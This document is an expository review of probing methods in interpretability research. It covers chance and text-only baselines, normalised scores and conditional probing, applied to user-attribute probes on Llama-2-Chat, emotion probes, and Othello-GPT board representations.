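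The probes scored between 72% and 83%, compared with 50% for both uniform chance and the majority baseline. Networks trained on the same number of unselected sentences did about as well. For one design, tense accuracy was 82.9% with mixed tenses in training and 82.8% with past tense only. Memorising verbs can't explain the scores, because no target verb or noun appeared in both the probe's training and test sets.

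Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized these randomly instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%, again with little difference between selected and unselected training sentences. An untrained encoder would be a useful comparison for the remaining margin above 50%, since random weights can also pass on information about words. Some present-tense sentences may also have remained after selection, because the automatic rules for identifying tense agreed with the original probing labels only 89% of the time.

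A synthetic experiment avoids that problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, independently of the correct answer. A probe could still predict whether a string contained c with accuracy considerably above chance. Accuracy on the main task stayed about the same for networks of all sizes, but the probe was less accurate on smaller networks, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant details.

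Although c was random noise in relation to the task, it was present in the input, and the probe's labels were true. The probe therefore correctly detects something that the network encodes but does not need for the task. A high score on a control task is different because the labels there are arbitrary.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found a similar gap between probe accuracy and grammatical performance in 32 language models. It compared how accurately three probes recovered sentence structure from each model with how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. No probe's accuracy significantly predicted the models' performance over the whole test. Among individual types of grammar, only agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and their antecedents showed a significant correlation, and a control probe unrelated to syntax fitted the data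 about as well.

### Information-theoretic objections

Hewitt and Liang assume that a high score can mean either that the representation is rich or that the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues rejected this contrast. They argued that the best probe for measuring how much information a representation contains about a property is the one that extracts the most, so there is no reason to prefer a weak probe. They proposed randomising the representation instead of the labels, with a "control function", and measuring how much more information the real representation provides than the randomised one.

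Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's contrast with an equation for the probe's cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability the probe gives to the correct tags. Let T be the tag and R the representation. Then:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before observing the activity, and I(T; R) is the mutual information between tag and activity. KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best ones possible given the activity, and is never negative. If H(T) is 3 bits and I(T; R) is 2.5 bits, a perfect probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, and a probe with a KL of 0.4 bits has a loss of 0.9 bits. Zhu and Rudzicz interpret a high I(T; R) as a sign of a rich representation and a low KL as a sign that the probe learned the task, so a low loss could reflect either.

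The equation doesn't quite capture Hewitt and Liang's worry. Word identity is informative about part of speech, so a representation that contains only word identity has a high I(T; R). A probe that memorises words benefits from that term, and its expected loss can't fall below what the activity allows. The equation separates the available information from how well the probe extracts it, but it doesn't separate learned grammar from word identity. Pimentel and colleagues' objection still holds on this point, though their own measure can't separate the two either unless the randomised representation preserves word identity. Conditional probing addresses the problem more directly by giving the probe word identity as well as the activity.

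The comparison with an encrypted document is still a good reason not to insist on the strongest possible probe. An untrained network can preserve almost all the information in a sentence, so training mainly changes how easily a probe can extract it. Restricting the probe or its training data reveals that difference.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to select a probe. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the labels depend on the word, and the word can be recovered from the representation. If the labels were independent of the representation, no probe could have scored 92.8% on them. The derivation can still work for choosing among probes on one layer with fixed labels, because the representation's information about the random labels is then the same for every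 probe. That information may differ between layers, so the derivation doesn't justify comparing selectivity across them.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment supports the equivalence only weakly. They trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on a multilingual language model and ranked the settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because measuring a single criterion by accuracy and by loss gave similarly low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural conclusion is that which probe is best depends heavily on how researchers measure selectivity.

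### Two chance levels in a word-learning study

Children learn that objects with the same name usually have the same shape, and can apply this to a new noun after one example. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models learn the same rule from an invented language. In "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", "mundi" names the shape shared by all blickets, while the words for colour and texture vary between blickets.

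The models matched familiar nouns to their shapes perfectly but scored 50% to 52% when choosing between two shapes for a new noun. Cacioli takes this as evidence that they didn't learn the rule that nouns go with shapes. But even a learner who knew the rule could expect only 50%, because nothing in the main test indicated which shape a new noun had. A further test gave an example first, which made the correct shape more likely. The example helped just as much when the question was about a different new noun, which is better evidence for Cacioli's conclusion.

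Cacioli also probed the models for the shapes of familiar nouns. The preregistered plan was to use three classes and count any accuracy above 33%, which is uniform chance, as success. On the 80 test items, random guessing would exceed that threshold about half the time.

The probe Cacioli trained in place of the planned one chose among ten shapes, so uniform chance was 10%. A threshold of 33% would have been demanding for this probe, but its accuracy of 99.2% in the sixth layer passed it easily. As a baseline, Cacioli randomly shuffled the labels 100 times, which gave an average accuracy of 11.5%. This measured average differs from the planned probe's chance level of 1/3 mainly because the two probes have different numbers of classes.

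The shuffled average may exceed 10% because the ten shapes were not equally common. The language had 32 familiar nouns, which can't divide evenly among ten shapes. If the nouns are equally frequent, frequency-matched guessing gives about 10.2% accuracy when the shapes are distributed as evenly as possible, and 12.8% on average when each noun gets a shape at random.

Cacioli concludes from the gap of about 88 points that the models encode the link between noun and shape, "not merely noun identity". Whether this follows depends on how Cacioli shuffled the labels, and "random shuffles of the label assignment" could mean two things. If the shuffle was item by item, even a probe that relied entirely on recognising nouns would be expected to average near 10%. If each noun kept one random shape, such a probe could have memorised many of the new pairs, because most nouns must occur more than once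 among the 80 items. A score of 11.5% would then be evidence against memorisation, provided the same nouns appeared in both the training and test sets.

Cacioli also trained models on a scrambled version of the language, in which the stable feature varied from noun to noun. Probes on those models reached about 87% accuracy, so the consistent link between nouns and shapes can account for only about 12 points.

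## User attributes and emotions that the text alone predicts

People reveal a lot about themselves in what they write to a chatbot. If a user mentions homework and bedtime, a probe that predicts "child" from the model's activity may depend on little more than those words. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on the text alone. This input-only baseline can score so close to perfect that a probe can barely improve on it.

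### Probes for a chatbot's user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display that shows users what a chatbot appears to assume about them and lets them correct it. They probed the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat for four user attributes. Age had four classes (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two.

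The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given attribute. The prompts for gender included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender", and those for the other attributes had similar instructions. A third of the education prompts added that the user might mention a diploma or degree. The classes were equally common, so the majority baseline equalled uniform chance.

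Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the model's activity. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) after the conversation and recorded the activity at the sentence's last token. For the control probes, they recorded it at the last token of the user's message. "Control" here refers to controlling the model, not to a control task. On conversations outside the training set, the reading probes scored 94% to 98% and the control probes 91% to 96%, each at its best layer.

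They then tested whether the directions the probes found affect the model's answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question by pushing the activity in ten layers towards contrasting classes, such as male and female. GPT-4 was then asked to match the answers to the classes, which guessing would get right half the time. It succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes' directions and on 80% to 93% with the reading probes' directions. Guessing would get 80% or more, at least 24 of 30, less than once in a thousand attempts.

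The probes that read the attributes slightly less accurately steered the model better. Some effects of steering were also hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Results were weaker with real users. Chen and colleagues applied the gender probes, without retraining, to comments by 3,044 Reddit users. Balanced accuracy was 85% for the reading probe and 70% for the control probe, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had 19 people use the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average.

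The 78% should be compared with a majority baseline. All 19 participants had a college degree or more, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women, so always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. Choosing that rule would have required knowing who would take part, so the result doesn't show that the probes failed, but it isn't evidence that they worked on real conversations either.

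### The same labels from the words alone

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, trained classifiers on the wording of the same synthetic conversations. The input was a list of n-grams, which are short runs of words or characters. Garg used single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters, weighted by TF-IDF, a formula that gives more weight to n-grams that are frequent in one conversation but rare in the others. A linear classifier on these features did about as well as the probes:

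| Attribute | Uniform chance | Text alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99%) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94%) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98%) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98%) | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the text classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the text classifier. The probes had a small advantage because Chen and colleagues reported the best layer for each. The text classifier did equally well with only the user's side of the conversation, so it didn't depend on the chatbot's replies.

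Some of the cues may be specific to these conversations. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the users' ages, its answers matched the intended labels in only 88% of cases, and most disagreements were between neighbouring age groups. The n-gram classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, reached 98%. It may have learned how the two role-playing models distinguished children from adolescents, information that GPT-4 did not have.

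Garg also trained the classifier on the conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, and Garg concluded that part of the cue is the writing style of the model that produced the conversations. The fuller results support this better for some attributes than for others:

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 only | Llama-2-Chat only | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
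|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| Gender | 95% | 77% | 76% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% | 90% |

The released data contain no education conversations from Llama-2-Chat. For gender, a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scores barely higher than one trained on GPT-3.5's, so the low score of 76% seems to come mostly from conversations that reveal less about gender rather than a difference in style. For age and socioeconomic status, training on the other model's conversations lowers the score by five and seven points, respectively, which fits Garg's explanation.

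A probe trained on one source and tested on the other would be more informative than the original probe. If it still predicted gender with 94% accuracy, where the text classifier's accuracy drops to 76%, the model's activity would have to contain something more general than the wording of one set of conversations.

### Ceiling, headroom and the normalised score

How much a probe could add depends on the headroom, the gap between the input-only baseline and the ceiling, which is the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the full input. If a is the probe's accuracy, b the input-only baseline and c the ceiling, Garg's normalised score is:

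normalised score = (a − b) / (c − b)

When the ceiling is 1, this formula gives rescaled accuracy with a text classifier as the baseline. Garg calls the baseline a "floor", but a probe can score below it, which makes the normalised score negative.

One of Garg's examples from biology shows why the score can be useful. The probes read a statistical property of genes from scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Garg measured success with R², the share of the variation in a number that the predictions account for. R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, which suggests that the network did much better on the first. But the amount of sequencing data per cell already gave an R² of 0.60 on the first dataset and only 0.13 on the second. With a ceiling of 0.97 on both, the normalised scores are similar:

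(0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 57%

(0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13) = 52%

Garg could not estimate the ceiling for published language-model probes and set it to 1. This can only lower a positive score, because the true ceiling may be lower, which would leave less headroom. A weak text classifier raises the score because it understates the baseline.

The normalised score is unstable when the headroom is about 0.02. For age, Garg reports normalised scores of 11% for the reading probe and −78% for the control probe. These figures imply that the text classifier was wrong on about 18 of 800 test conversations. A reading probe with 98% accuracy is wrong on 16, two fewer than the text classifier, so its score is 2/18, or 11%. A control probe with 96% accuracy is wrong on 32, 14 more than the text classifier, so its score is −14/18, or −78%.

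Each conversation therefore moves the score by almost six points. A published accuracy of 98% could be anything from 97.5% to 98.5%, so rounding alone could put the score anywhere from −11% to 33%. Uncertainty in the baseline has an even larger effect. The reading probe would score 33% if the text classifier's true accuracy were 97%, and −100% if it were 99%. Garg recognises this and relies on the raw accuracies for the user attributes.

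A baseline is an estimate even when the headroom is large, and significance tests often ignore its uncertainty. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The method subtracts a correction for surface differences between the suspect questions and a comparison set. Across different random splits of the data, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation results that served as the chance baseline. Including this variation raised the one apparently significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

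### Ten emotions in short descriptions

The baseline changes the result less in *From Encoding to Generation*, in which Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) probed a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for emotions. They used short descriptions of situations that people had written to go with an emotion word, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for "angry". They chose ten emotions with 400 descriptions each and kept a fifth for testing. They chose the layer by cross-validation within the training set and tested it only once, so the result isn't inflated by picking the layer that did best on the test data.

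| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the model's input word vectors | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF text classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The shuffled labels show that the probe's accuracy isn't luck, but the probe could still be relying on word cues. It closes 60% of the gap between uniform chance and a perfect score, (63.6 − 10.0) / (100 − 10.0), but only 20% of the gap between the text classifier and a perfect score, (63.6 − 54.6) / (100 − 54.6). The text classifier therefore gets most of the probe's margin above chance from words such as "scared", without using the model.

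The remaining nine points are still a real advantage. They amount to about 72 of the 800 test descriptions, and the difference is more than three standard errors even if the two classifiers' errors are independent. Better word vectors can't explain it, since a probe on the model's input vectors does no better than TF-IDF. The probe also reached 58.7% with only a quarter of the training data, more than the text classifier achieved with all of it. Because the headroom is large, the score is fairly stable, and moving the baseline two points up or down gives 16% or 23%.

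Bollepally and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of emotions, and these show where the model's advantage comes from. The last column gives the normalised score with a ceiling of 100%.

| Pair | Text alone | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% | −3% |
| Angry or furious | 57.2% | 60.9% | 9% |
| Devastated or sad | 66.7% | 75.5% | 26% |
| Sad or hopeful | 88.1% | 97.5% | 79% |
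| Lonely or furious | 92.7% | 98.8% | 84% |
| Furious or grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% | 84% |

Using the model's activity eliminates most of the text classifier's errors when the two emotions are very different. It helps little or not at all with near-synonyms, perhaps because nobody could do much better. For example, the writer of one description labelled "terrified" says only that a tornado came through their area last week, and "afraid" would fit just as well.

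The ceiling for all ten emotions is therefore probably well below 100%. If readers could never tell afraid from terrified or angry from furious using the descriptions, the ten classes would form eight distinguishable groups, and the best possible accuracy would be 80%. The probe's normalised score would then rise from 20% to 35%. This is only an illustration, because a probe's failure on a pair doesn't prove that the text lacks the answer. Testing how often human readers can guess the original emotion words would give a better estimate of the ceiling.

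### What a strong text baseline leaves open

Llama-2-Chat could have an elaborate representation of its user even though a list of n-grams predicts the labels equally well. If a user writes "I'm nine years old", a probe could predict the age whether the model infers a child's interests and abilities or merely registers the phrase. Garg accepts this and concludes only that the published accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of the user.

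Garg suggests testing on conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away, but no system could infer the attribute without some clue in the text. Researchers need text whose clues are hard for a simple classifier to learn, or whose clues change between training and testing. The Reddit comments come closest, which makes the reading probe's 85% the most interesting accuracy in the original work. To interpret it, researchers would need the score of an n-gram classifier trained on the synthetic conversations and tested on the same comments.

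Pimentel and colleagues' objection that all the information is already in the input applies here too. A powerful enough text classifier would reach the highest accuracy possible, and no probe on any model could beat it, so an input-only baseline is informative only if its classifier is deliberately limited. Garg's n-grams retain much of the detail of a conversation, but the classifier has to learn what they mean from a few thousand labelled examples. The amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds this baseline measures what the model contributes through its earlier training or its computation.

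The conclusion depends on the choice of limit, so Garg recommends reporting several baselines of increasing strength. Kazei (2026) does this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, comparing each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that use only the question and labels describing it. Before the model began its answer, the probes predicted whether it would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. They beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but the 2.2-point margin on Llama 3.2 3B was within the variation between test folds. Kazei warns that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because it uses the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines.

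Probes for refusals may be able to beat a text baseline by more than probes for user attributes can, because different models refuse different questions, whereas the user-attribute labels were fixed before Llama-2-Chat read the conversations. Even so, probes can beat a text baseline by a wide margin on some labels fixed in advance. Garg found that the spelling of place names predicts their coordinates with an R² of 0.61 worldwide, but Gurnee and Tegmark's published probes on two Llama-2 models reached 0.88 and 0.91.

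Chen and colleagues report that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and they took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. This argument is weak for the reading probes, which read the last token of a sentence that is the same after every conversation. That token's initial vector contains no information about the user, so accuracy has to start at chance and can only rise as later layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The rise shows that the model carries information to that position, but the information could be about individual words or an inferred attribute.

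The text classifier has access to the whole conversation, while the probe reads only 5,120 numbers at one token. For the probe to succeed, the network must have carried the relevant information to that token, which the comparison with n-grams doesn't account for. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of that information reaches the token without any learning.

Text classifiers can't undermine the evidence from steering, because n-grams can't change what the model writes. Steering shows that the probes' directions influence the answers in the expected way, but it doesn't quite show that the model represents the user. A direction learned from stereotyped conversations might represent topics such as dresses and make-up, and steering along it would then produce answers about those topics whoever the user was. The missing flights to Hawaii are harder to explain as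 a change of topic, but they are a single example.

### Combining the text with the activity

A probe can score below the text classifier and still pick up information the text classifier misses. Suppose a text classifier gets 90 of 100 examples right and a probe on the activity gets 85. With a ceiling of 100%, the probe's normalised score is −50%. But if the probe gets eight of the text classifier's ten errors right, a classifier that used both sources well could reach 98.

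Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues designed for this situation, measures what the activity R adds to a baseline description B of the input:

conditional gain = performance(B, R) − performance(B, 0)

The 0 means the second probe gets zeros in place of the activity. If we measure performance by the probe's loss in bits, the gain estimates how much extra information a probe of the chosen type can use. With unlimited data, the gain can't be negative, because the probe could always give the activity zero weight. Hewitt defends the underlying idea, that a system knows exactly those things that it makes easier to predict, in the blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*.

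The method helped explain why ELMo's first layer seems better at parts of speech than its second. Subtracting the score of a probe on the input word vectors leaves a gain of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the difference. The second layer had lost some information about the words themselves but kept almost as much of what context adds as the first layer had. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the input vectors don't provide also lasted into deeper layers than plain subtraction had suggested. The method didn't change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

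Conditional probing would be a fairer test of the user-attribute probes, especially the control probe for education, which scores 93%, compared with 97% for the text classifier. Garg reports conditional gains for other systems, including a network that plays Othello, but not for these probes. The gain for education could be at most about three points, because the text classifier misclassifies only about 3% of the conversations. The gain for emotions could be much larger, and with ideal classifiers and unlimited data it would be at least as large as the plain difference of nine points.

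To compare conditional gains between datasets, researchers also need to know the largest gain possible on each one, called the headroom. Garg trained small networks to estimate an effect from several studies of varying reliability, then tested them on studies with more sampling error. The probes predicted how much total weight the studies deserved, and the baseline used only the reported sampling errors. The conditional gain in R² was 95% of the headroom on both the original and the new data. The gain itself fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the new data, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because noisier studies provide less information about the right weights. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that the networks' representations had become half as good.

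## Othello boards and the baselines that change the verdict

A probe can score badly because its labels don't match the way a network stores the information. This happened with Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict moves in Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs did only slightly better on the trained model than on a randomised one, which suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. When other researchers changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", linear probes on the same model were over 99% accurate.

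### A network trained on lists of moves

Two people play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip several times in a game, so the list of moves determines the board but doesn't show it directly.

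Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model's only task was to predict the next square in a sequence such as E3, D3. It received neither the rules nor the state of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because another model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

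"Emergent World Representations" tests whether a model trained on Othello moves tracks the board. For each square, the paper trains a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from the model's activity after each move. Some probes are linear and read the 512 activity values of one layer. Others have a hidden layer, which lets them combine those values in nonlinear ways. For comparison, the paper also trains both kinds of probe on a network with random weights.

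### Judging an accuracy of 79.6%

The best linear probes, on the third layer, were right 79.6% of the time. Uniform chance is 33.3%, so by that standard the model seems to represent the board fairly well.

The paper gives two conflicting error rates for the majority baseline, which always answers "empty". The main text gives 52.95%, and a footnote gives 47%. Counting the empty squares supports the main text. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, which averages 30 squares, or 46.9%, over the first 59 moves. The majority baseline's accuracy is therefore about 47%, and its error rate is about 53%.

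A better guesser would also consider the square and the stage of the game, since the central squares are never empty and most others fill up late. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, calculated that guessing the most common state of each square at each move is right 61.8% of the time. Linear probes on the randomised network reached 73.3% at their best layer.

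The table shows how far the probes got from each baseline towards a perfect score. The probes with a hidden layer reached 98.3% on the trained model and 74.6% on the randomised one.

| Baseline | Accuracy of baseline | Linear probe (79.6%), rescaled | Hidden-layer probe (98.3%), rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 33.3% | 69% | 97% |
| Always "empty" | 47% | 62% | 97% |
| Most common state for the square and move | 61.8% | 47% | 96% |
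| Same kind of probe on a randomised network | 73.3% (linear), 74.6% (hidden layer) | 24% | 93% |

The choice of baseline hardly affects how to interpret the hidden-layer probe's result, but it matters greatly for the linear probe's. Li and colleagues used the randomised network as their main comparison and called the linear probe's improvement marginal. They concluded that if the model represented the board at all, it did not do so in a simple linear form. The linear probe did even worse on a model they had trained on about 140,000 games, mostly from championships, where its best score was 76.4%, only three points above its score on the randomised network.

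In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) say the same linear probes performed "close to random". This is reasonable only if "random" means the randomised network, which they mention in the same sentence. A reader who took it to mean guessing among three classes would expect an accuracy of about 33%, less than half the actual score.

The 73.3% may come from probes that recognise empty squares and guess the colour of the rest. Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the moves can tell whether a square is occupied, because a disc stays on the board once a player has placed it. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random on the others would be right on 46.9% + 53.1%/2, or 73.4%, of the squares. The close match doesn't prove that the probes work this way, but it suggests that they can get nearly all the information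 about which squares are empty, and almost none about colour, from a randomised network.

### Testing the hidden-layer probe

The accuracy of the hidden-layer probe could also mislead. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a record of the moves, even if the model had never done so. The randomised network is a check on this, and adding a hidden layer to the probe there raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 18.7 on the trained model. The probe evidently couldn't compute the flips from whatever record of the moves random weights preserve. But that record may be hard to use, so the check doesn't rule out that the probe computed some of the flips itself on the trained model.

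Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the model's predictions depend on the information the probe had found. They took 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For each position, they adjusted the model's activity in several layers until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the adjustment.

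This is strong evidence that the model represents the board and uses that representation. The negative verdict on the linear probes was therefore only about the representation's form.

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

Individual neurons gave the first sign of a different form. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves.

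This pattern makes sense for a model that predicts the moves of both players. If every disc switched colour, the legal moves for black would become the legal moves for white. A model that records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move can use the same rule for both players, but one that records black and white needs a separate rule for each.

Nanda trained one linear probe on the moves where black was about to play and another on the moves where white was. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and they were nearly negations of each other, so the direction of activity that indicated a black disc on one move indicated a white disc on the next. Nanda left out the first and last few moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier.

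Nanda and colleagues then trained one linear probe on all moves with the labels mine, yours and empty. Accuracy reached 99.6% in the best layer, compared with at most 75.0% for a linear probe with the labels black, white and empty. The model was the same, because they used the weights Li and colleagues had released.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same gap in a newly trained model:

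| Labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 90.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The labels also affect which layer looks best. With black and white labels, accuracy is almost flat and falls slightly towards the end, so a researcher might think the model gradually loses information about the board. With mine and yours labels, accuracy rises until the sixth layer and stays there. Li and colleagues' linear scores fell in a similarly misleading way, from 79.6% in the third layer to 76.9% in the eighth.

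Nanda and colleagues repeated the intervention test with the new directions. To change a disc from yours to mine, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activity in each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the 0.12 that the earlier, more complicated method achieved. The new labels therefore describe something the model uses, as well as being easier for a probe to predict.

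High accuracy with the right labels still doesn't show where the model uses the information. Hazineh and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time and found that interventions on the middle layers had the most effect, especially early in the game. Interventions on the last two layers had none, even though probe accuracy was near its peak there. They also trained a one-layer model and found that linear probes could read the board from its activity, but changing that activity didn't affect its predictions in the expected way.

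### Why the linear probe fails on colours

Suppose that a square is occupied. Let r be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is r × s:

| Player about to move | Owner of the disc | r | s | Colour, r × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
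| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Player about to move | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

Suppose the model's activity contains r and s as two separate directions. A linear probe gives black an advantage over white of ar + bs + k, where a, b and k are learned numbers. The probe is right in every row only if this advantage is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. The advantages in the first and last rows are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k. Those in the middle rows, −a + b + k and a − b + k, also add up to 2k. Since 2k cannot be both positive and negative, no linear probe can get all four rows right. With the labels mine and theirs, the probe needs only r, and a = 1 with b = k = 0 gives a perfect score.

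A linear probe could still get three of the four rows right, but training doesn't produce such a probe because it minimises cross-entropy loss. If the four rows are equally common, that loss is lowest when a, b and k are all zero, and the probe then gives black and white the same probability on every occupied square. Even if the model had a perfect linear record of whose disc is where, we would expect the colour probe to score only 73.4%, by recognising empty squares and guessing the colours of the discs.

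The scores on trained models are slightly higher, probably because the rows are not equally common. A move adds one disc for the player who makes it and flips others, so that player tends to have more discs immediately afterwards. If a move flips two discs on average, it shifts the balance by five, and each player leads by about 2.5 discs after moving. The board holds 34 discs on average over a game, so always guessing the colour of the player who has just moved would be right on about 54% of occupied squares. This would raise the overall accuracy to about 75.4%, close to Nanda and colleagues' 75.0% and Hazineh and colleagues' 75.8%.

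Li and colleagues' 79.6% accuracy is harder to explain, since later studies of the same released model found about 75%. Li and colleagues split individual positions rather than whole games between the training and test sets, so some test positions came from the same games as training positions. This overlap may have raised their accuracy, but a linear probe with only 1,536 weights per square has limited capacity to benefit from it.

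The published baselines for randomised networks differ far more. Nanda and colleagues list a linear probe on a randomised network at 34% to 37%, compared with Li and colleagues' 71% to 73%. The lower figures can't be a good estimate of the accuracy a probe can reach on such a network, because always answering "empty" would score 47%. They look like the result of a probe that didn't train properly. With a baseline of 37%, even the colour probe's 75% would seem to show that the model had learned a great deal about the board in linear form, whereas with a baseline of 73.3% it would seem to show almost nothing.

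A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product r × s, and Nanda suspected that the probe in the original study had done this. If so, the colour labels gave the probe an extra step to learn. Garg retrained probes on the released model with far fewer examples and found evidence for this: hidden-layer probes were 89.2% accurate with the labels black and white and 98.5% accurate with mine and theirs. A linear probe reached 98.6% with mine and theirs, so the hidden layer no longer helped once the labels suited the model.

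### A baseline that ignores flips

Garg built three input-only baselines to measure how much of the board a simple record of the moves would reveal. The first uses only the move number and the position of the square. The second adds whether a player placed a disc there in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third also includes who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would be if discs never flipped.

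| Classifier | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 62% |
| Recent moves added | 66% | 66% |
| Who placed each disc added | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on the model | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Hidden-layer probe on the model | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The first baseline almost exactly matches the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues calculated in a different way. The third is much stronger because it identifies all the empty squares and is right on about 64% of the occupied ones. Its remaining errors come from flips. The moves fully determine the board, so the best possible accuracy is 100%, and knowing the flips could add about 20 points.

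The linear colour probe scores below the third baseline, for a normalised score of −30%. Garg concludes that the placement of discs accounts for its accuracy. A score of 74.5% provides no evidence that the model tracks flips, but the same model has a normalised score of 92% with the labels mine and theirs, so its activity contains nearly all the information about flips. We would expect about the same negative score from a colour probe on a model with a perfect linear record of the board, because such a probe can detect which squares are empty and almost nothing else.

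Garg's baseline is subject to the same effect. Its features record whether the player about to move or the opponent placed the disc. From these features, a linear classifier gets 76% with the labels black and white and 80% with mine and theirs. A classifier built from many decision trees, which can combine this information with the move number, gets 80% and 81%. The 80% baseline for colours therefore comes from a nonlinear classifier. The linear probe is 5.5 points below that baseline but only 1.5 points below the linear one.

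Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 board positions, whereas Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games and found that about 100,000 training samples were enough. More training data might raise Garg's probe scores, which he describes as lower bounds. His baseline classifiers take the square's location as an input, which suggests that he trained them on all 64 squares together, giving them many more examples than any single probe had.

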